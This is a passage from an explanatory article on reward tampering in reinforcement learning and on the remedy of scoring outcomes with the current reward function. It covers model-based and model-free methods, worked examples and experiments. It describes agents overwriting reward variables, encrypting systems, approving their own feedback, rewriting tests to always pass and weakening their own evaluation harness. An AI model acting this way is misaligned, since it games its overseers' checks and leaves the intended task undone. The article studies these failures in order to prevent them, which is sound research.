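# Evaluating outcomes by the current reward function in model-based and model-free reinforcement learning

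## What it means to judge outcomes by the current reward function

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act from numerical rewards. Each time the agent acts, its surroundings change and it receives a reward. Over many repetitions, it shifts toward behavior that increases its total reward. Such agents have found strategies in Go, chess and StarCraft that no human player had thought of.

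Outside a sealed simulation, the process that computes an agent's reward is part of the agent's surroundings. It might be a program on a computer or a model trained on people's judgments. An agent able to change this process could raise its reward without doing its task. Designers can try to protect the process from the agent, or they can leave it where it is and change how the agent compares its options. Under the second approach, the agent scores every future it might bring about with the reward function in force when it chooses, even in futures where that function has changed. An agent with this rule is a current-reward agent. Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, call the rule current-RF optimization, where RF stands for reward function. They prefer it to protecting the process because they expect a sufficiently capable agent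 to find ways around most defenses.

### Basic vocabulary

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. At time step $t$ the world is in a state $S_t$ and the agent picks an action $A_t$. A transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, and these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A reward function $R$ assigns a number to each state. Textbooks often let the reward also depend on the action and the next state, which makes no formal difference. An episode is one complete run of the process, and a policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state.

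The agent's aim is a large return, meaning the sum of the rewards still to come. Most methods shrink distant rewards by a discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, so that the return from time $k$ is

$$G_k = R_{k+1} + \gamma R_{k+2} + \gamma^2 R_{k+3} + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 counts as 1 if it comes on the next step, 0.9 if it comes on the second step, and 0.81 if it comes on the third.

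Chance usually affects what happens, so agents work with expected returns. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ gives the expected return from state $s$ under the policy $\pi$. The Q-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ gives the expected return when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ from then on. A recursion links them:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,R(S') + \gamma V^\pi(S')\,]$$

An action's value is the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state, $S'$. The formula assumes that one fixed function $R$ supplies the reward at every step. If the agent can change $R$, the designer must choose which version to use inside the brackets.

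A model-based agent has a model of the transition function, which it may have learned from experience. It uses the model to predict the sequence of states that a candidate policy would produce (a rollout), adds up the rewards along the way, and chooses the policy whose rollouts score best. It could score these predicted states with any reward function it has access to. A model-free agent doesn't predict states. It keeps estimates of Q-values, or just a policy, and adjusts them after each step based on the reward it received. In its ordinary form, it has only those rewards to work with. For this reason, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, expect that most model-based algorithms would be fairly easy to convert into current-reward agents and that model-free ones may pose more of a challenge.

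### Observed, implemented and intended reward

The word "reward" can refer to three things that may differ when an agent can interfere with its own score. The observed reward is the number the agent receives at each step, whatever produced it. The implemented reward function is the program or learned model that computes this number at a given moment. The intended reward is the one that would match the task the designer wants done.

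Everitt and Hutter imagine an automated system administrator, a reinforcement learning program that monitors a computer system, blocks attacks and installs patches. Its engineers have carefully written a reward function based on the system's performance and integrity. The program finds a variable in the computer's memory that is perfectly correlated with its reward. It overwrites the variable to push its reward far beyond the normal range, then starts to encrypt the system so that nothing can lower the reward again. The engineers' function no longer determines this observed reward. The intended reward, which depends on how well the system runs, has either stayed the same or fallen.

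This is reward function tampering, an inappropriate influence on the implemented reward function that raises the observed reward while the task goes undone. The administrator is hypothetical, but real systems have similar vulnerabilities. Some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player execute arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves in the game, and that code could in principle redefine the score.

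Judging outcomes by the current reward function is meant to remove only the gain an agent can make by changing the function itself. It does not correct mistakes already in the function. If the engineers forgot to penalize some shortcut, a current-reward agent will take it as readily as any other agent. It also does not stop input tampering, in which the agent leaves the reward function alone and corrupts the information it receives, for instance by gluing a picture in front of the camera so that the task looks finished.

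### A reward function that the agent can change

To analyze tampering, Everitt and Hutter include the reward function in the state of the world. They split the state at time $t$ into a proper state $S_t$, which covers what the task is about, and a reward parameter $\Theta_t$, which determines the reward function implemented at that time. The observed reward is then $R(S_t; \Theta_t)$. The agent's actions can alter both $S_t$ and $\Theta_t$, but the rule $R$ never changes.

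Their model adds the simplifying assumption that the next proper state depends on the present proper state and the action, but not on the reward parameter $\Theta$. Changing $\Theta$ therefore changes a situation's score but not the situation itself. This is at least roughly true when the reward program only computes rewards. It fails when other parties can inspect the agent's reward function and respond to it, since the agent might then change its own goals to win a better contract.

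The running example is rocks-and-diamonds, a small grid on which the agent moves objects about in the manner of the puzzle game Sokoban. The grid holds three rocks, one diamond and a goal area. Two more tiles hold parameters, $\Theta_{\text{diamond}}$ and $\Theta_{\text{rock}}$, and the reward at each step is

$$R_t = \Theta_{\text{diamond}} \times (\text{diamonds in the goal area}) + \Theta_{\text{rock}} \times (\text{rocks in the goal area})$$

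At the start, the diamond parameter is +1 and the rock parameter is −1, which is what the user wants. A parameter flips between +1 and −1 when the agent stands on its tile. The most rewarding plan is therefore to step on the rock tile and then fill the goal area with both rocks and diamonds. Everitt and colleagues describe a variant based on the game Baba Is You, where words on the grid spell out some of the rules and the agent can push the words. The variant has more rocks than diamonds, so the agent gets the most reward by first pushing the reward word and then collecting rocks.

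### One changed subscript

Let $k$ be the moment at which the agent chooses and $m$ the last step of the episode. A standard agent looks for the policy that maximizes the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_t)$$

A current-reward agent maximizes the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_k)$$

Everitt and Hutter leave out discounting. With a discount factor, each term in either sum is multiplied by $\gamma^{t-k-1}$. The objectives differ only in the subscript on $\Theta$. The upper sum scores each future state with the reward function that will be in force when that state occurs, while the lower sum scores every future state with the function in force at the moment of choice.

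Suppose a plan has the agent flip the rock tile and end with one diamond and two rocks in the goal area. A standard agent counts 1 + 2 = 3 for each step spent in that position. A current-reward agent that evaluates the plan before the flip counts 1 − 2 = −1 for each of those steps. Both agents would count 1 for the diamond alone. Both may also predict that the flip will happen and that the observed reward will then be 3, but only the standard agent includes that 3 in its sum.

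At each step, the agent evaluates outcomes by the reward function in place at that time, so at step $k+1$ it uses $\Theta_{k+1}$. If the parameter has changed since step $k$, whether by accident or because the designer corrected it, the agent's choices follow the new function from then on. A designer might prefer an agent that always used the initial reward function, but such an agent would need some memory of that function, and memory can change too. Everitt and Hutter conclude that the analysis is much the same, because such an agent optimizes its current memory of the initial function.

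A theorem in Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, shows that an agent's incentive to change its own utility function depends on whether it scores future steps with its present function or with the one it will have by then. The agents in the paper can replace their utility function, which plays the part of the reward function and takes values from 0 to 1. For example, a chess program that plays through a text interface finds a bug that lets it submit a command setting its own utility to 1 in all circumstances. If the agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then, a policy that always issues the command collects 1 at every step, for a discounted total of $1/(1-\gamma)$, the highest possible. The paper calls agents of this type hedonistic. If the agent instead scores all future steps with its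 present function, the constant function is never used for scoring, so the agent gains nothing from setting its utility to 1.

In the chess example, the program's original utility function returns the reward that arrives with each description of the board. An agent that keeps judging outcomes by this function gains nothing by replacing it. But, as Everitt and colleagues concede, their result does not stop the agent from altering the chessboard program so that high rewards arrive for games it has not won. A current reward function protects against this only if it scores the states themselves instead of passing on the reward it receives. This requires query access, which means the agent can obtain a state's reward from the function without visiting that state.

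### The path from action to reward

A causal influence diagram is a graph that shows which quantities an agent could gain by manipulating. It has nodes for chance events such as states, for the agent's decisions, and for the rewards the agent maximizes. Arrows stand for causal influence, except that an arrow into a decision shows what the agent can observe when it decides. An action can affect only what lies downstream of it, and altering a quantity can increase reward only if a reward lies downstream of that quantity. So an agent may have both the means and a motive to manipulate a quantity that lies on a directed path from an action to a reward.

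With a modifiable reward function, the standard agent's first action $A_1$ reaches the next reward $R_2$ along two such paths:

- $A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2$, where the agent changes the proper state, for example by moving a diamond into the goal area
- $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$, where it changes the reward parameter

The designer wants reward to come by way of the state. The standard objective contains nothing that favors that path over the one through the parameter, and the agent will use whichever yields more. (An exception is a reward function that already gives the maximum everywhere, which leaves nothing to gain.)

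*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) redraws the diagram for the new objective. The rewards that count for $A_1$ now have arrows from the states and from $\Theta_1$, but none from $\Theta_2$ or any later parameter, so the path $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$ is gone. The agent could still score higher if $\Theta_1$ were different, for example if rocks already counted as +1, but $\Theta_1$ was settled before $A_1$, so no action can change it.

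Cutting that path leaves an indirect one, in which a changed parameter alters the agent's own next action and therefore the states that the current function scores. Time-inconsistency-considering (TI-considering) planners take this into account, while TI-ignoring planners plan as if all later choices will serve the current function. The argument also relies on the earlier assumption that the parameter has no direct effect on the proper state, and it requires the current function to score only the proper state. If the current function gave points for a particular setting of the parameter tiles, the agent would have an incentive to set them that way. The diagrams describe incentives, which indicate how an agent behaves as it becomes more capable. Everitt and Hutter state that the behavior of any actual agent also depends on its training algorithm, training data and random seed.

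### Where the idea comes from

The idea is older than its present name. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) described a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite raises its expected utility. It may even rewrite its utility function, if the new values are provably better according to the old ones. Everitt and Hutter think this may be the first work to encounter the problem and its solution, although Schmidhuber's typical utility function adds up incoming rewards and so has the same weakness as the one in the chess example. Several papers on the subject appeared in 2011. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau) studied agents that can alter their own inputs and whose code the environment can read and write. In a companion paper on self-modification, Orseau and Ring used value functions that Everitt and colleagues later recognized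 as equivalent to one of their own, which evaluates the future with the present utility function. Daniel Dewey argued that reward-maximizing agents will alter their environments to obtain reward whether or not they achieve their designers' goals, and proposed agents that hold a pool of candidate utility functions and learn which to weight most. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard) summarized that work and proved that an agent which judges changes to itself by its present utility function will not modify that function. One condition of the proof was that the agent changes itself only for a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues dropped this condition in 2016. They showed that if an agent foresees the effects of self-modification and starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by the original function. Everitt's 2018 doctoral thesis called the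 approach simulation optimization. The name current-RF optimization and the influence diagrams followed in 2019, and Everitt and Hutter revised their paper in 2021.

### The switch example

Rocks-and-diamonds is too large to solve by hand. The following problem, constructed for this text, is small enough that a few lines of arithmetic settle what any given method will do. At the start the agent has two options. It can take a diamond, which ends the episode, or it can press a switch, which pays 0 and brings it to a second state. There it can take a diamond or a rock, and either one ends the episode. The rewards are:

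| | Before the press | After the press |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond | +1 | +1 |
| Rock | −1 | +10 |

The discount factor is 0.9, so viewed from the start, a reward for the agent's first action counts in full and a reward for its second action is multiplied by 0.9.

In the modifiable decision process, the two columns are the reward functions that the parameter $\Theta$ can select, and the switch moves $\Theta$ from the left column to the right. The current reward function is therefore the left column for a choice at the start and the right column for a choice in the second state. The designer wants diamonds and no rocks, so the left column matches the intended reward, and no mistake in the initial reward function complicates the comparison.

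The agent can never receive the −1, because it can't reach the rock until it has pressed the switch, and by then the reward for the rock is +10. An agent that learns only from observed reward will therefore never see the −1, however many episodes it runs, whereas an agent with query access can look it up at the start. The diamond is still available after the switch is pressed, for the same reward as before, so pressing the switch and taking the rock are separate decisions, and a method can get one right and the other wrong.

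## Why temporal-difference learning follows whatever reward arrives

Temporal-difference learning (TD learning), a central family of model-free methods, updates its estimates after every step using the observed reward, instead of waiting for the episode to end. Each outcome is therefore evaluated by the reward function in force when it occurs. By default, TD learning optimizes the standard agent's objective, not the current-reward agent's.

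### The update rule

Suppose the agent moves from state $S_t$ to state $S_{t+1}$ and receives the reward $R_{t+1}$. Before the move, its estimate of the return was $V(S_t)$. Now it has a better-informed estimate, namely the reward it has just received plus the discounted estimate for the state it has reached. The TD error is the difference between the two:

$$\delta_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t)$$

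The learner then adds $\alpha\,\delta_t$ to $V(S_t)$, where the step size $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. With $\alpha = 0.5$, each update closes half of the gap.

Q-learning applies the same idea to Q-values. After taking action $a$ in state $s$, receiving the reward $r$ and arriving in $s'$, the learner forms the target

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

and moves $Q(s,a)$ toward it by the fraction $\alpha$. The maximum runs over the actions available in $s'$, and it counts as 0 if the episode has ended. This is a bootstrapped target, because everything after the first reward comes from the learner's own estimates. (A close relative named Sarsa, which a later section covers, replaces the maximum with the value of the action the agent actually takes next.)

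The world outside the learner enters the target through $r$ and $s'$. In the modifiable decision process, $r$ is $R(S_{t+1}; \Theta_{t+1})$, but the update rule receives only the resulting number. It has no access to the function or to the parameter. If the automated system administrator receives 10, the update is the same whether the 10 reflects a healthy system or an overwritten variable. After the update even the 10 is gone, and only its effect on the Q-value remains. The learner can't later go back and subtract whatever came from a tampered function, because a Q-value carries no record of its origins. (Learners that store their past transitions can replace the rewards in them, which is the idea behind the relabeled targets of a later section.)

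The value of $s'$ in the target estimates the next reward plus the value of the state after that, and so on to the end of the episode. The target therefore estimates a sum of rewards, each given by the reward function in force when it arrives, which is the standard agent's objective with discounting. A current-reward agent would need the same $\Theta$ in every term.

Letting the agent observe the reward parameter doesn't fix this. The learner would then keep separate Q-values for before and after a change, as it already does in the switch example, where pressing the switch leads to a different state. But it learns the values in the second state from the changed reward function, and the update target for pressing the switch adds those values to a reward from the original function as though both used the same scale.

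### The switch example under Q-learning

Suppose all Q-values start at 0, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, and the agent happens to press the switch and take the rock for the first few episodes.

In the first episode, pressing gives a reward of 0 and leads to a state in which both actions still have the value 0. The target is $0 + 0.9 \times 0 = 0$, so $Q(\text{start}, \text{press})$ stays at 0. Choosing the rock then gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, so $Q(\text{pressed}, \text{rock})$ moves halfway from 0 to 10, reaching 5.

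In the second episode, pressing again gives a reward of 0, but the best value in the next state is now 5. The target is $0 + 0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$, so $Q(\text{start}, \text{press})$ rises to 2.25 before the agent touches the rock a second time. Taking a diamond at the start gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, so with these starting values its Q-value can never exceed 1. After two episodes, pressing has the higher Q-value and keeps it.

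| Episodes completed | Q(pressed, rock) | Q(start, press) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 8.75 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 9.375 | 6.19 |
| Limit | 10 | 9 |

At convergence, pressing has a value of $0.9 \times 10 = 9$ and collecting the diamond has a value of 1. Q-learning has found the best policy for observed reward, and that policy never collects a diamond.

### How a tampered reward reaches untampered states

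The press itself produced a reward of 0, and the original reward function was in force when the agent chose to press. The 9 came from the next step, and bootstrapping can carry it back to much earlier steps.

If a corridor leads to the start and each step in it gives a reward of 0, the last state before the start acquires a positive value on the third pass through the corridor. The state before that one does so on the fourth pass, and the value continues to move back by one state per episode. The value of a state $n$ steps before the start eventually settles at $9 \times 0.9^n$. If a diamond were within reach there, taking it would be worth 1. Walking to the switch is still worth about 1.09 from 20 steps before the start, and its value falls below 1 only at 21 steps. While the agent is in the corridor, the reward function is unmodified, and every reward the agent receives is the one the designer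 intended.

The same mechanism makes TD learning useful. An agent learns to walk toward a distant diamond because the diamond's value passes back along the path. The update can't pass back the value of a distant diamond but not that of a distant rock, because both are numbers attached to the next state.

### Learning without bootstrapping

Monte Carlo methods wait until the episode ends, add up the discounted rewards that followed each action, and use that return as the target, without bootstrapping. In the switch example, the return from pressing and taking the rock is $0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$. With the same step size, $Q(\text{start}, \text{press})$ rises to 4.5 after one episode. The agent learns to tamper sooner than under Q-learning because the first update uses the full return and doesn't depend on intermediate estimates.

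Policy-gradient methods can do without values altogether. They adjust the policy directly, making an action more likely in proportion to the return that followed it. The simplest one, REINFORCE, changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ by

$$\alpha\, G_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(A_t \mid S_t)$$

where the gradient is the direction that makes the chosen action more probable and the return $G_t$ sets the size of the step. Suppose the policy keeps one adjustable preference for each action and converts preferences to probabilities with the usual softmax formula, so that at first it presses the switch half the time. One episode of pressing and taking the rock, with its return of 9, raises the probability of pressing from 50% to about 99% at a step size of 0.5. One episode of taking the diamond would have raised the diamond's probability only to about 62%.

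In both methods the return is a sum of observed rewards, so removing the bootstrap changes how fast a tampered reward spreads but not whether it counts. Everitt and colleagues conclude more generally that an algorithm has an incentive to tamper if it learns from a reward signal delivered step by step and what it learns can capture the effect of tampering. In their grid with the movable words, a standard agent quickly discovered that it could collect more reward by changing the reward function. It appeared to outperform a current-reward agent when measured by the reward it collected, but did much worse when measured by diamonds.

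### When the best policy would still do the task

In the switch example, tampering is the best way to collect observed reward, so a perfect learner would tamper too. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) studied a setting in which a perfect learner would still do its task, and found that a standard learner did not.

The main task, DoorKey-8x8, is a small grid on which the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The reward for success is up to 1, with more for finishing early, and the reward for failure is 0. Metoyer added an internal reward modeled on drives such as hunger. The agent has three needs, which it relieves by seeing new views, picking up objects and opening or closing doors. Each need starts at 0.5 and grows a little with every step. The agent's drive is the sum of the squared needs, and its internal reward at each step is the amount by which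 the drive falls, or a penalty if the drive rises. Since the drive starts at $3 \times 0.5^2 = 0.75$ and can't go below 0, the internal rewards in an episode add up to at most 0.75.

One of the agent's seven actions normally does nothing. In the tampering condition, this action set all three needs to zero, which gave the agent a reward equal to its entire drive at once. Metoyer trained the agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common policy-gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy. PPO weights each action by its advantage, meaning how much better the outcome was than a learned value estimate. Metoyer ran 20 random seeds in each of four settings, which combined two growth rates for the needs with two ways of scaling the advantages. Agents learned to solve the task in 2 of 80 runs with the reset action and in 71 of 80 runs on the same seeds without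 it. In a second task, KeyCorridorS3R1, they succeeded in 0 of 20 runs with the reset action and 20 of 20 without it.

An agent that maximized its reward would not have failed in this way. An episode that misses the goal earns at most 0.75. Metoyer computed the shortest solution for each of 200 layouts of the grid and added one or two presses of the reset action. On every layout, the best such plan reached the goal and returned at least 1.46, while the trained agents averaged about 0.7. So the reward favored solving the task, and the failure came from how PPO learned.

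The agents' choices stayed close to random, so they had not learned to press the button constantly either. They picked up the key in 73% to 92% of episodes but opened the door in only 14% to 17%. Depending on the setting, they spent between 6% and 27% of their steps on the reset action, compared with 14% for a random policy. Metoyer's explanation, which the experiments did not test, is that a nearly random agent presses the reset so often that its needs stay low and it already collects almost all of the 0.75. Pressing the reset brings small rewards immediately and often, which may mask the rare reward for reaching the goal. The training logs fit this explanation. The median run first reached the goal after about 27,000 of its 2 million steps, but of the 77 runs that reached it and later failed, only 7 had learned the task to any degree before failing.

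A small penalty for pressing was enough to restore learning. In one of the four settings, a penalty of 0.1 per press raised the number of successful runs from 1 of 20 to all 20, while a penalty of 0.01 raised it only to 3. PPO with no internal reward succeeded in 11 of 20 runs on the same seeds, so in that setting, without a penalty, a helpful internal reward that the agent could produce by itself was worse than no internal reward.

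Metoyer's reset action is input tampering, not reward function tampering, because the agent overwrites the needs that the internal reward formula takes as input and leaves the formula itself unchanged. Scoring outcomes by the current reward function would therefore not have changed the reward for each press. Unlike the switch example, the experiment separates what maximizes observed reward, which the previous section's causal diagrams deal with, from what a learner driven by observed reward ends up doing. An easily obtained reward can lead such a learner away from the optimal policy, even when that policy calls for no more than a press or two.

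In a follow-up, *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) got the same result with internal rewards found by an automated search rather than designed by a person. The search looked for rewards that helped PPO learn when no reset action was available. Adding the reset afterwards cut the success rate on DoorKey, averaged over training, from 0.829 to 0.136. Metoyer had predicted this collapse in a public protocol before running the test. Both papers rely on PPO and small grids. The first also did not test different strengths of PPO's push toward random exploration. That setting could matter a good deal because the failed policies were nearly random.

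### Whether trained agents pursue reward

Metoyer's agents left half of the available reward uncollected, so it would be odd to describe them as pursuing reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that this description is wrong for trained agents in general. Turner defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing its task to completing the task without getting reward. He concedes that reinforcement learning could produce such agents but argues that it doesn't do so by default.

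The update rule strengthens whatever computations led to reward. For example, if a robot receives reward whenever it puts trash in a can, the reward strengthens its decisions about trash and cans, because those are the decisions it was making at the time. The robot might later work out that pressing a certain button also triggers the reward. But nothing in its history has strengthened the pursuit of reward itself, so it has no motive to press the button. It even has a motive not to, since pressing would reinforce more pressing and the trash would stay on the floor.

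Turner expects some readers to cite the convergence theorems, which guarantee that algorithms such as Q-learning eventually find the policy with the highest return. Those theorems assume that the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Turner points out that if people learned that way, everyone would eventually seek out a sufficiently rewarding drug, even one on the other side of the world. Real agents don't explore like that, and one that did would soon destroy itself. In a note added in 2023, Turner limited the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, including PPO and REINFORCE.

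The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in a discussion titled *when is reward ever the optimization target*, objects that the conclusion fails even within those limits. Gwern's example is a choice between two levers, only one of which gives a reward. A simple network trained with REINFORCE learns to pull the left lever, and if the reward moves to the right lever, it keeps pulling the left one until further training slowly reverses the habit. That network fits Turner's description. A recurrent network, which has a memory, can behave differently if it receives the history of its own rewards and is trained through many such swaps with the same algorithm. After a swap, it pulls the wrong lever perhaps five times and then switches without further training, because it has learned to track where the reward is. The outer algorithm, REINFORCE, only strengthened what had worked, but this produced an inner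 algorithm that seeks reward because that worked best.

Other participants point to systems that explicitly search for high scores. AlphaGo picks moves by their estimated chance of winning, and a common way to improve a language model's output is to generate several answers and keep the one a reward model scores highest. One participant with a background in neuroscience argues that any capable agent that plans by predicting future reward will optimize for it, and that humans do this too, though badly.

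The two sides agree about what the update does but disagree about how a network trained by those updates will behave in situations its training did not cover. Gwern's example shows that policy-gradient training can produce a reward-seeker, but the network in it saw its own rewards and trained on a task where tracking them was the only way to do well. Neither condition held for the trash robot. Turner also leaves open the case of a language model that goes through reinforcement learning after training on text. That text includes discussion of reward, so thoughts about reward could be present early enough for reinforcement learning to strengthen them.

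### If the agent never tries the switch

The exploration part of Turner's argument holds exactly for a tabular Q-learner. If the agent never presses the switch, $Q(\text{start}, \text{press})$ keeps its initial value of 0. The agent takes the diamond in every episode, and the value of doing so approaches 1. Its behavior looks the same as that of an agent that has evaluated the rock and rejected it.

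A little random exploration can upset this. Suppose one action in ten is random and the agent took a diamond in its first episode. It now presses the switch only by accident, about once in 20 episodes. When it first arrives in the second state, it has no preference between the diamond and the rock. If it takes the rock, one more press is enough to raise the value of pressing above any value it could get from a diamond, and the agent tampers in nearly every episode after that. If it takes the diamond, it will discover the rock only when it presses the switch by accident and then also chooses the rock by accident, which happens about once in 400 episodes. Designers include these random actions so that the agent can find better ways of doing its task.

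Initial values also matter, and designers sometimes set them all high to encourage exploration. If every Q-value in the switch example started at 5, collecting one diamond would lower the estimate for that action to 3, and the untried switch, still at 5, would become the most attractive option. In a neural network, the estimate for an untried action depends on what the network has learned about similar actions, so it could be above or below 1.

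Early in training, an agent might hit the reward button by chance, so Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the agent can foresee what pressing it would do. This helps if the agent uses its foresight to protect the goals it has already learned, as Turner expects. But an agent that plans by adding up the rewards it predicts it will observe doesn't need to press the button by accident to discover the reward. If its model correctly predicts the reward of 10, it will value pressing at 9 before it has ever pressed the button.

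## Giving the agent a reward function it can query

In the switch example, a planner can score the rock at −1 instead of the predicted 10 only if it can run the original reward function on a state it has never visited. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't provide this query access, because the agent receives rewards only for the states it enters. Everitt and Hutter observe that query access brings the agent closer to decision theory, in which a utility function can compare any outcomes, including ones that never happen.

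The designer needs a reward function that the agent can call, such as a program that takes a description of a state and returns a number. A person who presses a button when satisfied, or a thermometer whose reading serves as the reward, can respond only to what has already happened. If the reward comes from one of these, the designer has to build a substitute that predicts the person's reaction or the reading.

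To query the reward function at time $k$, the agent passes in a predicted proper state $S_t$ and the present reward parameter $\Theta_k$, and gets back $R(S_t; \Theta_k)$. The designer must therefore decide which parts of the world count as the reward parameter, because the world's dynamics don't determine this. In rocks-and-diamonds, stepping on a parameter tile counts as tampering only because the designer interprets that tile as part of the reward function. Suppose the automated system administrator's reward program reads a passing mark from a configuration file. If the designer treats the file as part of the reward parameter, every query uses the file's present contents. If the designer overlooks it, the file belongs to the proper state, so the agent predicts what the file will contain after an edit, and a plan that lowers the passing mark scores higher.

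The function must also accept whatever the agent's model produces. In many recent world models, a neural network called an encoder compresses each camera image into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and the world model predicts only the next embedding. A reward function that expects pixels can't score such a prediction. The planner in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) therefore works on embeddings throughout. Its encoder turns the current view and a picture of the goal into 256 vectors of 1,280 numbers each. The planner tries many action sequences in the world model and scores each one by the mean squared difference between its predicted final embedding and the goal's. It carries out the first action of the best sequence, then plans again.

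### Where the function comes from

The simplest way to provide a reward function the agent can query is for the designer to write it in code. Tampering then requires altering the program or the values it reads.

In practice, the agent can sometimes access the reward function's code. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) uses an environment in which a language model solves arithmetic puzzles. The prompt contains a solution function with a blank for the answer and a test function that checks it. The model returns both functions and earns full reward if its solution passes the test it returned. It can replace the test with one that always passes, or delete the check that it has used each number only once. Both are reward function tampering, and neither would help if the answer were scored with the test from the prompt. Even then, the model could alter the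 puzzle's numbers inside the solution function, so that the test checks the answer to an easier puzzle.

Few real tasks have a reward function that someone can write down, so designers often train one on human feedback. A reward model takes all the feedback received so far, $D_1, \dots, D_t$, and computes the parameter $\Theta_t$. If people have compared pairs of video clips of the agent's behavior, for example, the model fits the parameter to explain as many of their choices as possible. The agent can query the learned reward function about states that nobody has judged, but the rewards it returns there may be wrong, and a planner may exploit the errors, as the next section explains.

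Every new piece of feedback is an opportunity to tamper with such a function. Everitt and Hutter imagine a program that runs a city's services and learns the residents' preferences through a website. It discovers that it can submit preferences itself and soon approves all its own actions. They also describe a version of rocks-and-diamonds with two advisers in place of the parameter tiles. Visiting the expert sets both parameters to their intended values, while visiting the fool, who is happy with anything, sets both to +1. A current-reward agent sees no value in planning a visit to the fool, because it scores the consequences with its current parameters. But it may run into the fool by accident, and from then on its current function rewards rocks. Everitt and Hutter advise designers to make sure accurate feedback is much more likely to reach the agent than false feedback. A designer could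 also finish training the reward model and freeze it before the agent starts to act (a later section describes an experiment of this kind). This prevents tampering through feedback but rules out later corrections.

The third source is a model regressed on observed rewards, meaning that the agent fits it to the rewards it has received. Many model-based agents learn their rewards this way. The agent can query this model about any state, but Everitt and Hutter warn that planning with it is less similar to planning with the current reward function than it looks. A rocks-and-diamonds agent that steps on the parameter tiles a few times by accident will collect some tampered rewards, and a good model will learn to predict them. The agent will then prefer plans that tamper. This problem begins as soon as the training data contain a tampered reward, and a more accurate model will reproduce the tampered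 rewards more reliably.

Leaving the reward parameter out of the model's inputs doesn't fix this. If the agent saw a rock in the goal area 30 times before the flip, at −1, and 10 times after it, at +1, the best single prediction is the average, −0.5, and if the counts were reversed it would be +0.5. Including the parameter and holding it at its present value works only if the data cover that value. In the switch example the data can't cover it, because the agent never receives the −1. A regressed model's prediction for the rock before the press could be 0, 10 or any other value.

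### Initial, current and updated functions

A current-reward agent uses its present reward function to judge a change to that function before making it. Once the change has happened, scoring by the current reward doesn't help the agent return to the old function. In the second state of the switch example, a current-reward agent takes the rock, while an agent that still used the initial function would take the diamond.

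Such changes can persist in real systems. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) examines agents that rewrite their own harness, the code that runs and evaluates a language model. Each iteration inherits the previous one's modified components, so a weakened check stays weakened and later changes build on it. If each iteration also scores its plans with the evaluation code it inherits, then once that code has been tampered with, later iterations use the tampered version as their current reward function.

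Using the initial function would avoid this, but at later times the initial function exists only as a stored copy. Let $M_k$ stand for the contents of that copy at time $k$. The agent then maximizes the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; M_k)$$

which is the current-reward objective with $M$ in place of $\Theta$. If pressing the switch also overwrote the copy, the agent would take the rock after all. The designer gains something only to the extent that the copy is harder to change than the function in use, for instance because it sits in read-only memory.

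A protected copy also preserves the designer's mistakes. In the 2021 version of rocks-and-diamonds, the initial function wrongly rewards rocks, and visiting the user's tile corrects it. An agent that relies on the initial function keeps collecting rocks after the correction, while a current-reward agent switches to diamonds.

When people keep supplying feedback, the reward function keeps changing. A current-reward agent uses the latest version at each step and treats it as fixed while scoring a plan. (A later section discusses whether the agent should also foresee that its later choices will follow later versions.) The agent could instead score each outcome with the version it expects to have when that outcome occurs. It would then benefit from what it is going to learn, but, like a standard agent, it would also gain by influencing the updates.

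Everitt and Hutter discuss two designs meant to keep the benefit without the incentive. In direct learning, the agent treats the intended reward function $\Theta_*$ as an unknown fact and the feedback as evidence about it. It can't change the fact, and a consistent reasoner can't plan to shift its own beliefs in a chosen direction, because the average of its possible later beliefs equals its present belief:

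$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,P(\Theta_* \mid \text{data})\,] = P(\Theta_*)$$

If the agent understands that the fool approves of everything, it learns nothing from the fool and has no reason to consult him. But someone has to specify how likely each piece of feedback is under each possible $\Theta_*$, including feedback that the agent has corrupted. The agent can't learn this from experience, because it never observes $\Theta_*$. An agent that finds the fool as credible as the expert may consult both and average their answers.

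In the other design, the agent predicts what feedback people would have given if it had followed some fixed, harmless policy, fits the reward function to that feedback, and uses the result to score its real plans. If the harmless policy stays in the half of the grid where the agent can find only the expert, the fool has no influence. But the agent may ignore a genuine correction that people would not have made under the harmless policy. Both designs require heavy computation. Everitt and Hutter see both as applying the current-reward idea one level up, since the agent keeps its current method of learning rewards fixed and lets the learned function change.

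### Observations or beliefs as input

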